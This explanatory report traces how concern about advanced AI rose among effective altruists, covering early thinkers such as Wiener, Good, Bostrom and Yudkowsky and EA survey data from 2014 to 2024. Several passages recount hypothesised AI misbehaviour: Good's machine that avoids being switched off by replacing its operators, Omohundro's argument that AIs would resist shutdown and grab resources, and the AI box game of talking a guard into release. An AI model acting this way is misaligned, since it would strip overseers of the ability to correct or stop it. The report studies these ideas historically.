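# How AI risk became a priority for effective altruists and the AI safety movement: capability progress and persuasion

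## What changed, and what are the competing explanations?

Members of the effective altruism (EA) movement use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. The movement grew out of several small groups. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to find out which charities achieve the most. In 2009 the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, with Bernadette Young, launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. The name came in 2011, when supporters voted to call an umbrella charity the "Centre for Effective Altruism", according to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*. In the movement's first survey, in 2014, global poverty was the most popular cause, and GiveWell rated all of the top three charities highly. The fourth was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organisation focused on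 the risks of artificial intelligence.

Over the following decade, the concern behind that fourth choice became a top priority. By September 2026, Trump administration officials were denouncing effective altruism by name. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) connects this hostility with the movement's reputation for warning that AI could end humanity. People who took part in the shift toward AI risk disagree about what caused it.

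### The movements and their vocabulary

Effective altruists call the choice between problems "cause prioritisation". Three questions usually guide it, which Effective Altruism Concepts' *Importance, neglectedness, tractability* roughly describes: how much better would the world be if people solved the whole problem, how solvable is it, and how much attention does it already get?

The movement's introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, compares pandemics with terrorism. Terrorists have killed around 500,000 people in the past 50 years, while COVID-19 alone killed more than 21 million in under five. Yet the United States spends about $8 billion a year on preventing pandemics and about $280 billion a year on counterterrorism. Pandemics therefore rank higher on importance and neglectedness. For tractability, the introduction gives examples of useful things to fund, such as research on pandemic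 policy and vaccine trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers to get results quickly. The comparison is rough, since some of the $280 billion may be why the death toll from terrorism is so low, but it shows the style of reasoning. The same reasoning supports an argument that AI alignment is neglected. Hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps millions, work on making AI more powerful, while a few thousand researchers work on the alignment problem, which is how to make sure that AI systems at least as capable as people still further human values.

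The rationalist community is older than EA. It gathered around the blog Overcoming Bias and later LessWrong, and its members wanted to reason more clearly and correct for their own biases. Many of them worried early about advanced AI, above all the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose ideas shaped MIRI, founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. The two communities have always shared many members, and some outsiders see no point in separating them. In *EA Safety*, Rao (2026), who has blogged alongside the rationalists for nearly twenty years, groups them together as "the EA formation". But the distinction matters for the question of who changed whose mind, because the rationalists largely held the view that other effective altruists later adopted.

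The AI safety movement consists of the researchers, funders and campaigners who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI, though "AI safety" can have a broader meaning. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the field should include any research aimed at reducing harm from AI, including bias and invasions of privacy, but find that people in the field often speak and act as though its main concern were catastrophes from future systems. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, use a more exact term, "AI existential safety", for preventing AI from posing risks at least as morally significant as human extinction. More generally, an existential risk is a risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

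Sympathetic and critical accounts agree that the AI safety movement is closely tied to EA. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom and says EA heavily influenced its development. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which is hostile to the movement, adopts an earlier description of it as an "epistemic community" with common methods and overlapping funders that grew mainly outside universities. Still, the members of the two groups differ. In 2024 the company AE Studio surveyed about 250 effective altruists who did not work on technical alignment and about 125 alignment researchers. Most of the researchers were under 30, while most of the effective altruists were over 30. Men outnumbered women by almost nine to one among the researchers and by about two to one among the effective altruists, who also put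 more weight on compassion. AE Studio found its respondents by posting on two forums, so the exact proportions are not very reliable, but a rise in concern in one group need not have the same cause as a rise in the other.

### How participants remember the shift

A member of the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, asked for the social and historical story of EA's turn to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The member had taken the giving pledge in 2014, drifted away, and returned in 2017 to find the movement two or three times the size and existential risk far more prominent. The turn would itself be some reason to follow if careful people had thought hard and the best ideas had gradually won, but much less of one if it came from who happened to work in the same building in Oxford, or from a large funder changing direction. The member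 wrote that the ideal test would be to go back to 2008, put MacAskill, Ord and Bostrom in different countries, and see what changed.

One respondent attributed the change mostly to a perception that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks behind most AI advances since 2012, was moving faster than expected, and to a handful of key people prominently becoming more concerned. The respondent thought it may also have been a natural progression, since Ord had always worried about existential risk and 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers-advice organisation, had made it a focus from very early on.

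Another contributor described a shift from the top. A minority of ordinary members, mostly from LessWrong, had always thought AI risk supremely important, but this person's impression was that the view was much more common inside the Centre for Effective Altruism. From about 2015, the people who held it asserted themselves more and won over other leading figures one by one. A third contributor pointed to an essay by Karnofsky, who was by then helping to run Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder (called Coefficient Giving since late 2025). Karnofsky had heard the case for AI risk in 2007 but, as he recounts in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, accepted it as a real risk only by early 2015.

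These are participants' recollections, as some of them warned, and nobody in the thread supported them with counts. The person who said the shift came from EA's leaders had watched from a distance and had stopped following EA closely by the time those leaders were supposedly changing their minds. Another contributor worked on AI risk and suspected that this had biased their account.

Some veterans doubt that there was much of a turn. One commenter on *When Did EA Start?*, a post that places the movement's birth between 2008 and 2012, said the long-term future had been one of four major themes since at least the first EA Summit in 2013, alongside poverty, animal welfare and building the movement. Another recalled that MacAskill was already a longtermist in 2012, but thought his 2015 book *Doing Good Better* had left the subject out. On that account, the leaders' opinions changed less than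 their public message did. A third commenter replied that nobody denies these ideas were present early on, but that people noticed one of them coming to dominate the funding and the introductory material. Both accounts can be true, in which case an explanation has to cover both when leading people adopted these views and when they began presenting them to newcomers.

### Two changes that people run together

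The Forum question was about longtermism, but much of the discussion was about AI. One contributor pointed out that Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, says he is not a longtermist and has said Karnofsky "isn't even much of a longtermist". If the movement's largest donor gave heavily to AI safety without accepting longtermism, longtermism cannot fully explain the funding. The same contributor proposed that the important changes were in two other beliefs, neither of which concerns the moral worth of future generations. People came to think it not so implausible that human-level AI would arrive within a couple of decades, and that the world was neglecting the danger, in that almost nobody in the field had even checked how hard alignment would be.

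There are at least two separate beliefs here. One is about how much the far future matters. The other is about timelines, the estimates of when human-level or transformative AI will arrive, where "transformative" means causing a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A person can hold either without the other. A longtermist who expects such AI in three centuries might sensibly work on pandemics, while someone who cares only about people now alive has an obvious motive to work on AI if they expect it in fifteen years and fear it.

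A rough calculation shows how strong the second person's case can be without giving any weight to the unborn. About 8 billion people are alive today, so a project that lowered the chance of extinction in their lifetimes by one hundredth of a percentage point would save 800,000 of them in expectation. *Effective altruism in depth* cites GiveWell's estimate that insecticide-treated bednets save a child's life for about $5,500 on average. At that rate, the project would save lives at least as cheaply as bednets if it cost no more than about $4.4 billion.

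This argument depends on whether any known project lowers the risk by that much. In *antimonyanthony's Shortform*, an EA Forum user objects that the needed estimates do not exist, and reports having seen no compelling case that an extra dollar or hour spent on alignment competes with GiveWell's charities if one sets the far future aside. If future generations count, a far smaller reduction in risk would suffice. The case for longtermist priorities also depends on the argument about AI. Many longtermists, when pressed to name existential risks, put AI first for this century, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) concludes that doubts about the AI argument would make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive again. Concern for the far future and concern about AI support each other, which is probably why people remember adopting them as a single change,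 but they could have done so at different times and for different reasons.

Both persuasion and news of technical progress changed the mind of at least one AI researcher. In *Diary of a Doomer*, he recalls starting university in 2007 and meeting an enthusiast for the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who convinced him that the creation of AI would be the most important event in human history. He still thought it was probably at least a century away. Then he learned about deep learning, and in an afternoon he cut his estimate to a couple of decades.

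### What to expect if each explanation is right

Three competing explanations lead to different expectations. The capability explanation attributes the change to progress in what AI systems can do. The persuasion explanation attributes it to people, writings and meetings that argued the case, rather than to new results in AI. The third attributes it to money and institutional strategy. In the harshest version of the third, Gleiberman's *Effective Altruism* calls the movement a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism, the project of remaking human beings through technology, and treats talk of safety and existential risk as part of the disguise.

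| Main cause | Timing | Who moves first | People who heard the case early and were unmoved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability progress | Concern rises after striking results in AI, also among people with no tie to EA, and levels off when progress slows | Those who follow the research most closely, whatever their rank in the movement | They change when the results arrive, without needing a new argument |
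| Persuasion | Concern rises after books, conferences and private conversations, even in years with little technical news | Those closest to the persuaders, then those who trust them | They change when the case is clearer or a more credible person makes it |
| Money and strategy | Concern rises after grants, jobs and outreach plans; public statements trail private views | Funders and heads of organisations, then people who want grants and posts | They go along without conviction, keep quiet or leave |

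All three rows describe conversion, in which members change their minds. A group's average can also move through composition, when different people join and leave. Suppose 20 of 100 members put AI first, and 200 newcomers arrive, half of whom also put AI first. The share doubles from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their mind. The member who asked the Forum question remembered the movement doubling or tripling in about three years, so composition could account for a lot. Composition alone would leave early sceptics as sceptical as before, and it fits any of the three causes, because news, books and money can all attract recruits.

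Timing is easy to misread as evidence for one explanation over the other. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which made the case for taking the alignment of very capable AI seriously, came out in 2014, when deep learning was already advancing quickly, so a rise in concern in 2015 fits both persuasion and capability progress. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applied a sharper test to a shift in the opposite direction. He thought that over about three years people in the community had become less confident in sudden leaps and very short timelines, and less gloomy. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, he argued that new evidence could not be the whole explanation, because many of the arguments that seemed to have changed people's minds could have appeared more than a decade earlier.

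The same test is also a problem for the persuasion explanation. If a thoughtful listener heard an argument for years and stayed unmoved, the argument alone was not enough, and a later change of mind needs another explanation. That could be a better statement of the argument, a respected endorser, or a machine that did something new. Early listeners such as Karnofsky are especially informative because they come closest to holding the argument fixed while other things vary, though in his case several things varied at once.

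Whether funders or members prioritized AI risk first is also less decisive than it appears. The effective altruists AE Studio surveyed rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk, yet predicted that their fellow members would rank AI risk near the top. Actual funding matched that prediction better than it matched the members' own views, which AE Studio interpreted as a sign that funders such as Open Philanthropy rated existential risk higher than members did. This pattern is equally consistent with funding having driven the shift and with persuaders having won over the leaders but not yet the other members. The survey also left out technical alignment researchers, who are presumably among the most convinced.

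It is hardest to judge what would have happened if the movement had never existed. A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot* doubts that the movement made much difference to public opinion. The commenter argues that *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* had spread the idea of dangerous machine intelligence long before, and that recent progress in language models might have led the Pope and the United Nations to issue the same warnings anyway. That may be right about the Pope and the public in the 2020s, but it does less to explain why people inside EA came round around 2015, when there were no such language models.

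## Who worried about advanced AI before deep learning worked, and why?

People feared that machines might take over before computers existed. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler called for every machine to be destroyed before machines came to rule the world. In 1951 Alan Turing expected that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and at some stage take control. Luke Muehlhauser (2012) collected these passages and about a dozen more in *AI Risk & Opportunity* while he was running the Singularity Institute. He concluded that the ideas had developed over many decades as they passed from person to person, rather than being invented by a few great men.

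### Machines that do exactly what they are told

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued against the common reassurance that people can always step in because nothing comes out of a machine that they have not put into it. His counterexample was an IBM checkers program that used the record of past games to adjust how much weight it gave to each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who had written it.

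Wiener worried that a machine might act so fast that its operators would understand what it was doing only after the damage was done. He also worried that a machine might pursue the wrong goal. If an army trained a learning machine on war games whose rules for winning differed from the country's actual goals, the machine might win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart". Wiener compared such machines to the magic in old stories, which grants wishes literally and ruins the people who make them.

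Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, objected in the same journal four months later. A machine "is not a genie", he wrote, in a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that it has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from those. But Wiener's argument also applied to machines without a will. One of his examples was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner by filling the warehouse with bottles nobody will buy. Later writers also saw much of the danger in Samuel's "subsidiary intentions", because a machine with one goal may work out that it needs to achieve several others first. Samuel was more convincing in implying that programmers can take care over what they specify. Wiener partly agreed. In U.S. News & World Report's interview *Machines Smarter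 Than Men?*, he said the danger was real but was "essentially intellectual laziness".

Later writers who worried about AI seem to have reached Wiener's point independently. Muehlhauser's timeline has no entry for Wiener's 1960 article, and in the 2013 LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a contributor was struck by how much the article overlapped with the site's themes. The legal scholar Richard Posner discussed similar risks in a 2004 book, and a MIRI blog post quoted in the *Timeline of AI safety* described his analysis as apparently independent of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. This is some evidence that the concern did not depend on one circle of friends, although all of these people could have drawn on the same science fiction.

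### The intelligence explosion

Wiener thought machines could be dangerous even if they were less intelligent than people. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) asked what would happen once they were more intelligent. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any person could, that machine could design a still better one, and human intelligence would be left far behind. He called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

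Good wanted someone to build the machine soon, because he thought human survival depended on it. Citing an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, he suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain", since it might make people redundant. By 1970 he was more worried about control. In a passage Muehlhauser quotes, Good explained that people could not count on switching the machine off, because it could recommend its own operators, advise that they be well paid, and later replace them with robots. He wanted an association to study the problem and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980.

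In 1965, Good answered an economic objection to building intelligent machines. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that a machine that only matched a person would be a poor bargain, but that twice the money could probably buy an ultraintelligent one. Good (1962) had earlier described a similar progression, from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, to one with that of a baby for many times the expense, to "the baby Newton and better" for a little more.

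Good showed that each machine could design a better one, but not how much better or how soon. Whether an explosion follows depends on both. If the first redesign improves performance by 10 points and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches 20, however long the process runs. If every redesign instead brings the same gain in half the time of the one before, there is an explosion.

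In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) gave two reasons to expect fast progress even without better designs. A human-level AI would think twice as fast each time its hardware doubled in speed. And once one AI had mastered a field, others could copy its program and gain the same skill immediately, whereas every human expert has to train from the beginning. Both are good reasons to think that AI would not stay at human level for long, but they do not show that a single machine could overtake the rest of the world in days. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated that possibility in 2008, with Hanson doubting that one project could get so far ahead of everyone else. The book of their debate includes guest posts by Carl Shulman, who later became influential among effective altruists.

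### From building the machine to making it safe

The first organisation devoted to the risks of advanced AI began with a plan to cause an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000, when he was 20. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute stated its purpose in tax filings up to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It started work on a programming language for AI in 2001 and cancelled the project in 2003.

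Accounts differ on how much safety was part of the institute's original plan. A copy of the Wikipedia article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* says that the institute was founded to accelerate AI and dates its focus on risk to 2005. Yet "Friendly" was in its stated purpose from the start, and Yudkowsky published a long text called *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001. His recollection in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) explains how both could be true. For some time he had accepted Friendly AI as a consideration without really believing that he could fail. He had thought that any superintelligence humanity survived long enough to create "would be too smart to be corrupted or lost".

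In late 2002, Yudkowsky looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and concluded that, so far as they were coherent, they would have killed everyone. He decided not to go ahead until he knew it was safe. The Singularity Institute changed its stated purpose in 2007, and *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, later described its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

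Yudkowsky credits the change to an insight into optimisation, the process of searching for whatever scores highest by some measure, and does not mention any new result in AI. He wrote this six years later, as part of a series on learning to think rationally, so his account may be neater than what happened. But the field was producing little news that could have changed his mind. In 2005 Bostrom noted that general AI seemed to have had no dramatic breakthrough in recent years.

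### Why intelligence would not guarantee good goals

Yudkowsky gave up the belief that a sufficiently intelligent machine would also be good. In the argument against that belief, "intelligence" means only skill in achieving goals, whatever they are. To use an example Bostrom published in 2003, a machine could be extremely good at making paperclips and have no other goal. It might fully understand that people don't want to be turned into paperclips and still not share that preference.

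The things people value are a tiny subset of the things a machine could pursue, so a machine's goals will probably conflict with human values unless somebody takes great care. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro added that sufficiently advanced AIs would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, whatever their final goals, because both help with nearly anything else. That gives a machine with strange goals, which might otherwise simply be useless, a reason to resist being switched off and to take things people need.

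Karnofsky, the GiveWell co-founder, restated the argument in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) and wrote that it had always seemed to him to skip important steps. At least one step does need more support. The small share of goals that would suit people does not by itself make a good outcome unlikely. Almost no possible arrangement of metal is an aeroplane, yet engineers build aeroplanes because they do not choose arrangements at random. Yudkowsky's best answer is that engineers learn from crashes, but with a machine able to kill everyone there may be no second attempt. He compared the situation to stepping on ground that might hide a landmine, where a clever argument for taking the step is no protection. His answer depends on the first failure being fatal, which in turn depends on something like Good's intelligence explosion.

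Some people accepted the danger but rejected the plan. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, commented on Yudkowsky's post that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also thought the solution would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a careful project would be beaten by a less careful one. Another commenter replied that there was no point in being first to build a machine that nobody knew to be safe.

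### "Astronomical Waste"

These arguments were about whether AI was dangerous. They did not show that preventing the danger deserved more money than preventing malaria. The case for that ranking came largely from a short philosophical paper that hardly mentions AI. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, began with the cost of delaying the settlement of space:

- The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10¹³ stars.
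- Advanced technology might get 10⁴² computer operations per second out of the resources of each star, and a human brain needs about 10¹⁷. Each star could therefore run 10²⁵ simulated minds, and the supercluster 10³⁸.
- If each of those lives lasts about a century, every century of delay costs 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ per second.

For readers who doubted that a computer could run a human mind, Bostrom made a second estimate that counted only biological humans, with 10 billion around each star. The loss was still more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

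Bostrom argued that these numbers were a reason to prioritize reducing extinction risk over speeding up technological progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people can speed up or slow down the settlement of space by only years or decades, so a delay would waste a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction would waste all of it. If the usable future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of it, which is as bad in expectation as an extra percentage point of extinction risk. Bostrom estimated that reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He concluded that, for a utilitarian, the rule "Maximize expected aggregate utility!" simplifies to "Minimize existential risk!"

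The size of the population makes no difference to the choice between speed and safety, since it multiplies the value of both, but it matters a great deal to the choice between safety and helping people now. That second choice also depends on several assumptions, most of which Bostrom stated: that the future lives would be worth living, that more good lives are better than fewer, and that a life counts about the same whenever it is lived. He argued that the last two could be relaxed a good deal without changing the conclusion.

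The main objection Bostrom considered was that morality concerns only people who exist or will exist anyway, and that nobody is wronged by never being born. On that view, extinction would cut short the lives of the six billion people then alive by an average of perhaps 40 years each, or 240 billion years in total. Bostrom accepted that this loss, though terrible, was in the same range as the harm from poverty, hunger and disease, so existential risk would no longer automatically come first. He replied that some people now alive might survive to enjoy the settlement of space if medicine learned to halt ageing. He thought it would be overconfident to put the chance below 1%, and even a 1% chance of living for billions of years matters a lot. But anyone who accepts this reply also has a strong reason to hurry, because people are dying of old age in the meantime, so the reply does not restore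 the simple rule to minimise existential risk.

The part about extinction caught on. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that people now usually use the phrase to mean the value lost by failing to settle space, not by settling it late. In the year GiveWell was founded, a stock-market speculator blogging as Peter (2007) endorsed, in the blog post *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom's argument that philanthropy should go mainly to preventing the extinction of intelligent life. But to put AI first, a person convinced by Bostrom's paper also had to believe the arguments about the intelligence explosion and about goals.

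### The dates they expected

Early worriers disagreed about whether the danger was close, and they gave weak reasons for their dates. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before 2000, but he presented the date as an opinion. He pictured a very large artificial neural network and noted that, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, a hundred billion dollars might pay for one for every neuron in the brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that human-level machines were feasible within fifty years, and ten years later he gave 2040 as the date.

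In 1998 Bostrom estimated when computers would match the processing power of the human brain. He calculated that the brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses that carry some 100 signals a second at perhaps 5 bits each, which comes to roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second. Moravec had scaled up from the computing power needed to do the retina's job, which engineers knew how to do on a computer, and got only 10¹⁴. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Reaching the lower figure would take about six doublings, and reaching the higher one about sixteen. With speeds doubling every 12 to 18 months, Bostrom expected computers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. He offered "a wild guess" of fifteen years for the software.

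The hardware arrived on time. By October 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, well past Moravec's figure, but there was still no human-level AI. This did not refute Bostrom, who had allowed up to ten more years for ordinary AI researchers to get such machines, but it showed that a count of operations could establish little on its own. In 2008 he explained that he had only been making the case for superintelligence by about 2033, and that he put the probability at less than 50%.

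He also did not foresee which methods would make progress on the software problem. In 1998 he thought backpropagation, the training method later used for deep learning, worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well". He remained concerned even though the breakthrough had not come and he had guessed wrong about methods, because his concern rested mainly on what was at stake. Good had reasoned the same way in 1970, arguing that even if the chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving soon was small, the consequences would be so enormous that it was not too early to think about it.

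### Which founders of effective altruism already agreed

By the late 2000s, people were discussing these ideas in several places. Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Hanson started Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky's posts there later formed the basis of LessWrong. The EA Forum history lists Ord, MacAskill and Shulman among the members of Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians. Their membership shows that they could easily have come across the arguments, but not that they accepted them.

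Shulman is the clearest example of someone involved with AI risk before EA existed. In August 2005 he took part in one of Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiments, in which one player pretends to be an AI locked in a computer and tries to talk the other into letting it out. Shulman played the guard and let the AI out. He later became a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute and co-wrote the institute's account of its aims. Nick Beckstead also stated his views early, in a 2013 doctoral thesis called *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, which committed him to longtermism but not necessarily to AI as the top priority.

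Ord is harder to classify. He reportedly worried about existential risk, but he founded Giving What We Can on the basis of a calculation about curing blindness. He worked out that a charity could cure one person for about £24, so an academic who lived like a student and gave away about £1 million over a career could cure around 42,000 people. Sixty-four people joined in the first year and pledged a total of $21 million. Ord may well have held both views, since a person can fear extinction and still think eye operations are the best use of money. The evidence for MacAskill's views in this period comes mostly from other people's memories. Karnofsky was still unconvinced about AI, and GiveWell funded only global health and development until 2014.

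The two groups nevertheless shared a stage at the first EA Summit in 2013. It had four keynote speakers: Karnofsky; the philosopher Peter Singer, whose work had inspired much of the giving to the poor; and the technology investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, both major early funders of work on AI risk.

Deep learning's successes after 2012 came too late to have started these worries. Other kinds of progress did play a part, since Wiener was reacting to a program that beat its author and Bostrom to the growth of supercomputers. But the arguments alone had won little support. The Singularity Institute was founded thirty years after Good called for an association, and the fundraising drive that Thiel backed for it in the winter of 2005–06 had a target of $100,000. The case was mostly in print by 2003, so something else is needed to explain why it later spread and AI risk became a top priority,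 and faster progress in AI is one possible explanation.

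## How far did priorities shift, and when?

Effective altruists have surveyed themselves since May 2014, when a small team put a questionnaire online. In *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, Hurford, Reese and colleagues analysed the answers of 813 people who said they could, however loosely, be described as effective altruists. Respondents ticked every cause they supported.

| Cause | Supporters | Share of the 813 |
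|---|---|---|
| Poverty | 579 | 71% |
| Risks from AI | 332 | 41% |
| Other existential risks | 301 | 37% |
| Animals | 296 | 36% |
| Other far-future concerns | 233 | 29% |
| At least one of AI, other existential risks and the far future | 441 | 54% |

AI risk was therefore not a fringe interest in 2014. It had slightly more supporters than animal welfare, which people usually count among the movement's founding causes. But respondents could tick a cause without giving it any money, and donations suggest a wider gap between the causes. In the same survey, 211 people had given to the Against Malaria Foundation and 77 to MIRI. AI risk's rank among the causes changed over the next ten years.

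Nobody has a list of all effective altruists, so the results depend on who sees the survey link and answers. In 2014 the organisers posted it on LessWrong but not on the websites of GiveWell, Giving What We Can or 80,000 Hours, and 288 of the 813 came through the LessWrong link. This probably inflated support for work on existential risk, which was 45.5% among those people, compared with 40% among those who came from the movement's Facebook group and 34% among those the organisers had contacted personally. (The report marks this difference as statistically significant in its table but describes it as not significant in its text.) But the effect can't have been enormous, since a third of even the least worried group supported the cause. The organisers also messaged 200 randomly chosen members of the Facebook group. Only 28 replied, and 39% of them supported work on existential risk, almost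 the same as the 40% among people who had come from the group without being messaged.

The later surveys over-represent highly engaged members. Rethink Priorities, the research group that runs them, estimated that the movement had about 6,500 active members in 2019, of whom about 2,315 (36%) were highly engaged, but highly engaged members made up 44% of that year's respondents. Because they also rate AI risk higher than other members do, the survey averages probably overstate the movement's concern a little.

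### From support to joint first place

Since 2015, EA Survey respondents have rated each cause on a five-point scale, from deserving no resources to being the top priority. There was no survey in 2016. Moss and Schmiess explain in *EA Survey 2020* that repeated changes to the list of causes make some comparisons difficult. For instance, "environmentalism" became "climate change" in 2018, and the organisers began asking separately about pandemics and nuclear war. AI risk stayed on the list throughout, so its rating is easier to follow than most.

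Global poverty was clearly in first place in 2015. In 2017, 41% of about 1,450 respondents still named it as their top priority, and Rethink Priorities again found it the most popular single cause in 2018. In 2019 AI risk came third in the share of "top priority" answers, slightly behind climate change. In 2020 AI risk and research on cause prioritisation had about the same average rating, behind only global poverty. Elsey and Moss report in *EA Survey* that by late 2022 AI risk and global poverty had the highest ratings, with biosecurity close behind. AI risk and global health and poverty tied for first place in the 2024 survey, which had about 1,850 respondents and seems to be the latest with published results. About 35% called AI risk a top priority, and about 30% said the same of global health and poverty.

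The share of respondents who call a cause the top priority is a poor measure of change because the survey's rules differed between years. In 2018 the form told respondents to choose one top priority. In 2019 they could choose several, and 278 of the 1,687 people who chose any chose more than one. Combining the two highest ratings, "top priority" and "near-top priority", gives a safer comparison. On that measure, AI risk rose from between 44% and 49% of respondents in 2019 to about 70% in 2024. Global poverty also rose, from 62% to about 70%, so some of the increase may come from respondents rating everything higher or from how the analysts counted people who weren't sure, but AI risk gained more than twice as much as global poverty.

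Much of the rise came before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. AI risk's average rating increased steadily from 2019 to 2022. The 2022 survey ran in November and December, so some respondents had probably tried ChatGPT by the time they answered, but it can't explain the rise over the previous seven years.

Growing longtermism does not explain the most recent rise either. In 2022, 46% of respondents agreed that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration when doing good, and 37% disagreed. By 2024, average agreement had fallen by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, while AI risk's rating had risen. Respondents who agreed with the statement still rated AI risk higher than those who did not.

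### Converts, newcomers and leavers

The 2019 survey is the most useful for telling whether individuals changed their minds or the community's membership changed, because it asked people directly whether they now prioritised a different cause from the one they favoured when they first became involved. Of the 1,944 who answered, 42% said they did. Rethink Charity, which ran the survey, found that among the switchers who named their old cause, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 11% from climate change. When asked to pick one broad cause, about 54% of the switchers chose the long-term future and existential risk.

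Multiplying 42% by 54% gives about 23%, so nearly a quarter of all respondents seem to have been converts to that cause. Another calculation from the survey gives a similar figure. About 41% of all respondents chose the long-term future, and 55% of those people had switched causes since joining, which comes to 22% of all respondents. By this count, converts made up slightly more than half of the cause's supporters, and the rest, about 18% of all respondents, had favoured it from the start.

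Conversion was common, but few people moved the other way. Of those who chose global poverty, 84% had never changed cause.

The 23% is only a rough estimate of how many people came to worry about AI. Most respondents did not say which cause they had moved to, so the analysts inferred it from another question. Someone who switched from AI risk to pandemics would count as a convert to the long-term future. The long-term future category also included causes other than AI. It was chosen by 85% of those who had rated AI risk a top priority, but also by 46% of those who had rated climate change a top priority.

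Some people who switched priorities may not have changed their opinions. Two commenters on *New data suggests the leaders priorities represent the core*, an analysis by 80,000 Hours co-founder Todd, described their own experiences. One remained agnostic about longtermism but had put the community's preferences ahead of their own, and thought this might have looked like a conversion from the outside. The other had cared about the long-run future since about 2009 but for years had not known how to act on it. Both would probably look like converts in a survey that asks what people prioritise.

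The largest gap in the evidence concerns people who left. If 70 of 100 members favoured reducing poverty and 30 favoured the long-term future, and half of the poverty supporters then quit, the long-term future's share would rise from 30% to 46% without anyone changing their mind.

There is some evidence that this happened. In 2019, disagreement over causes was the second most common reason survey respondents gave for having become less interested in EA over the previous year, and the survey only captured people who were still willing to fill it in. One commenter on Todd's analysis thought they knew many more people who had become longtermists than had left because of longtermism, but was not sure that the same was true of the whole community. Another commenter had the opposite impression. Both relied on anecdote, and it is easy to lose touch with people who have left.

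Settling whether poverty supporters changed their minds or left would require following the same individuals for years. An easier method, raised in the discussion of the 2020 survey, is to estimate how many poverty supporters in each year's intake should have switched causes, then check whether the number of supporters has fallen by more than that. This would still require an assumption about how quickly people change their minds.

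The growing share of highly engaged respondents explains only a small part of the rise in support for work on AI risk. Highly engaged people made up 44% of respondents in 2019 and 55% in 2022. In 2022, 47% of them gave their highest rating only to long-term causes, compared with 26% of everyone else. If those two percentages had held throughout, the change in the mix of respondents would have raised the overall figure by only two or three percentage points, from about 35% to about 38%. Support for work on AI risk also rose within each group.

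### Did the leaders move first?

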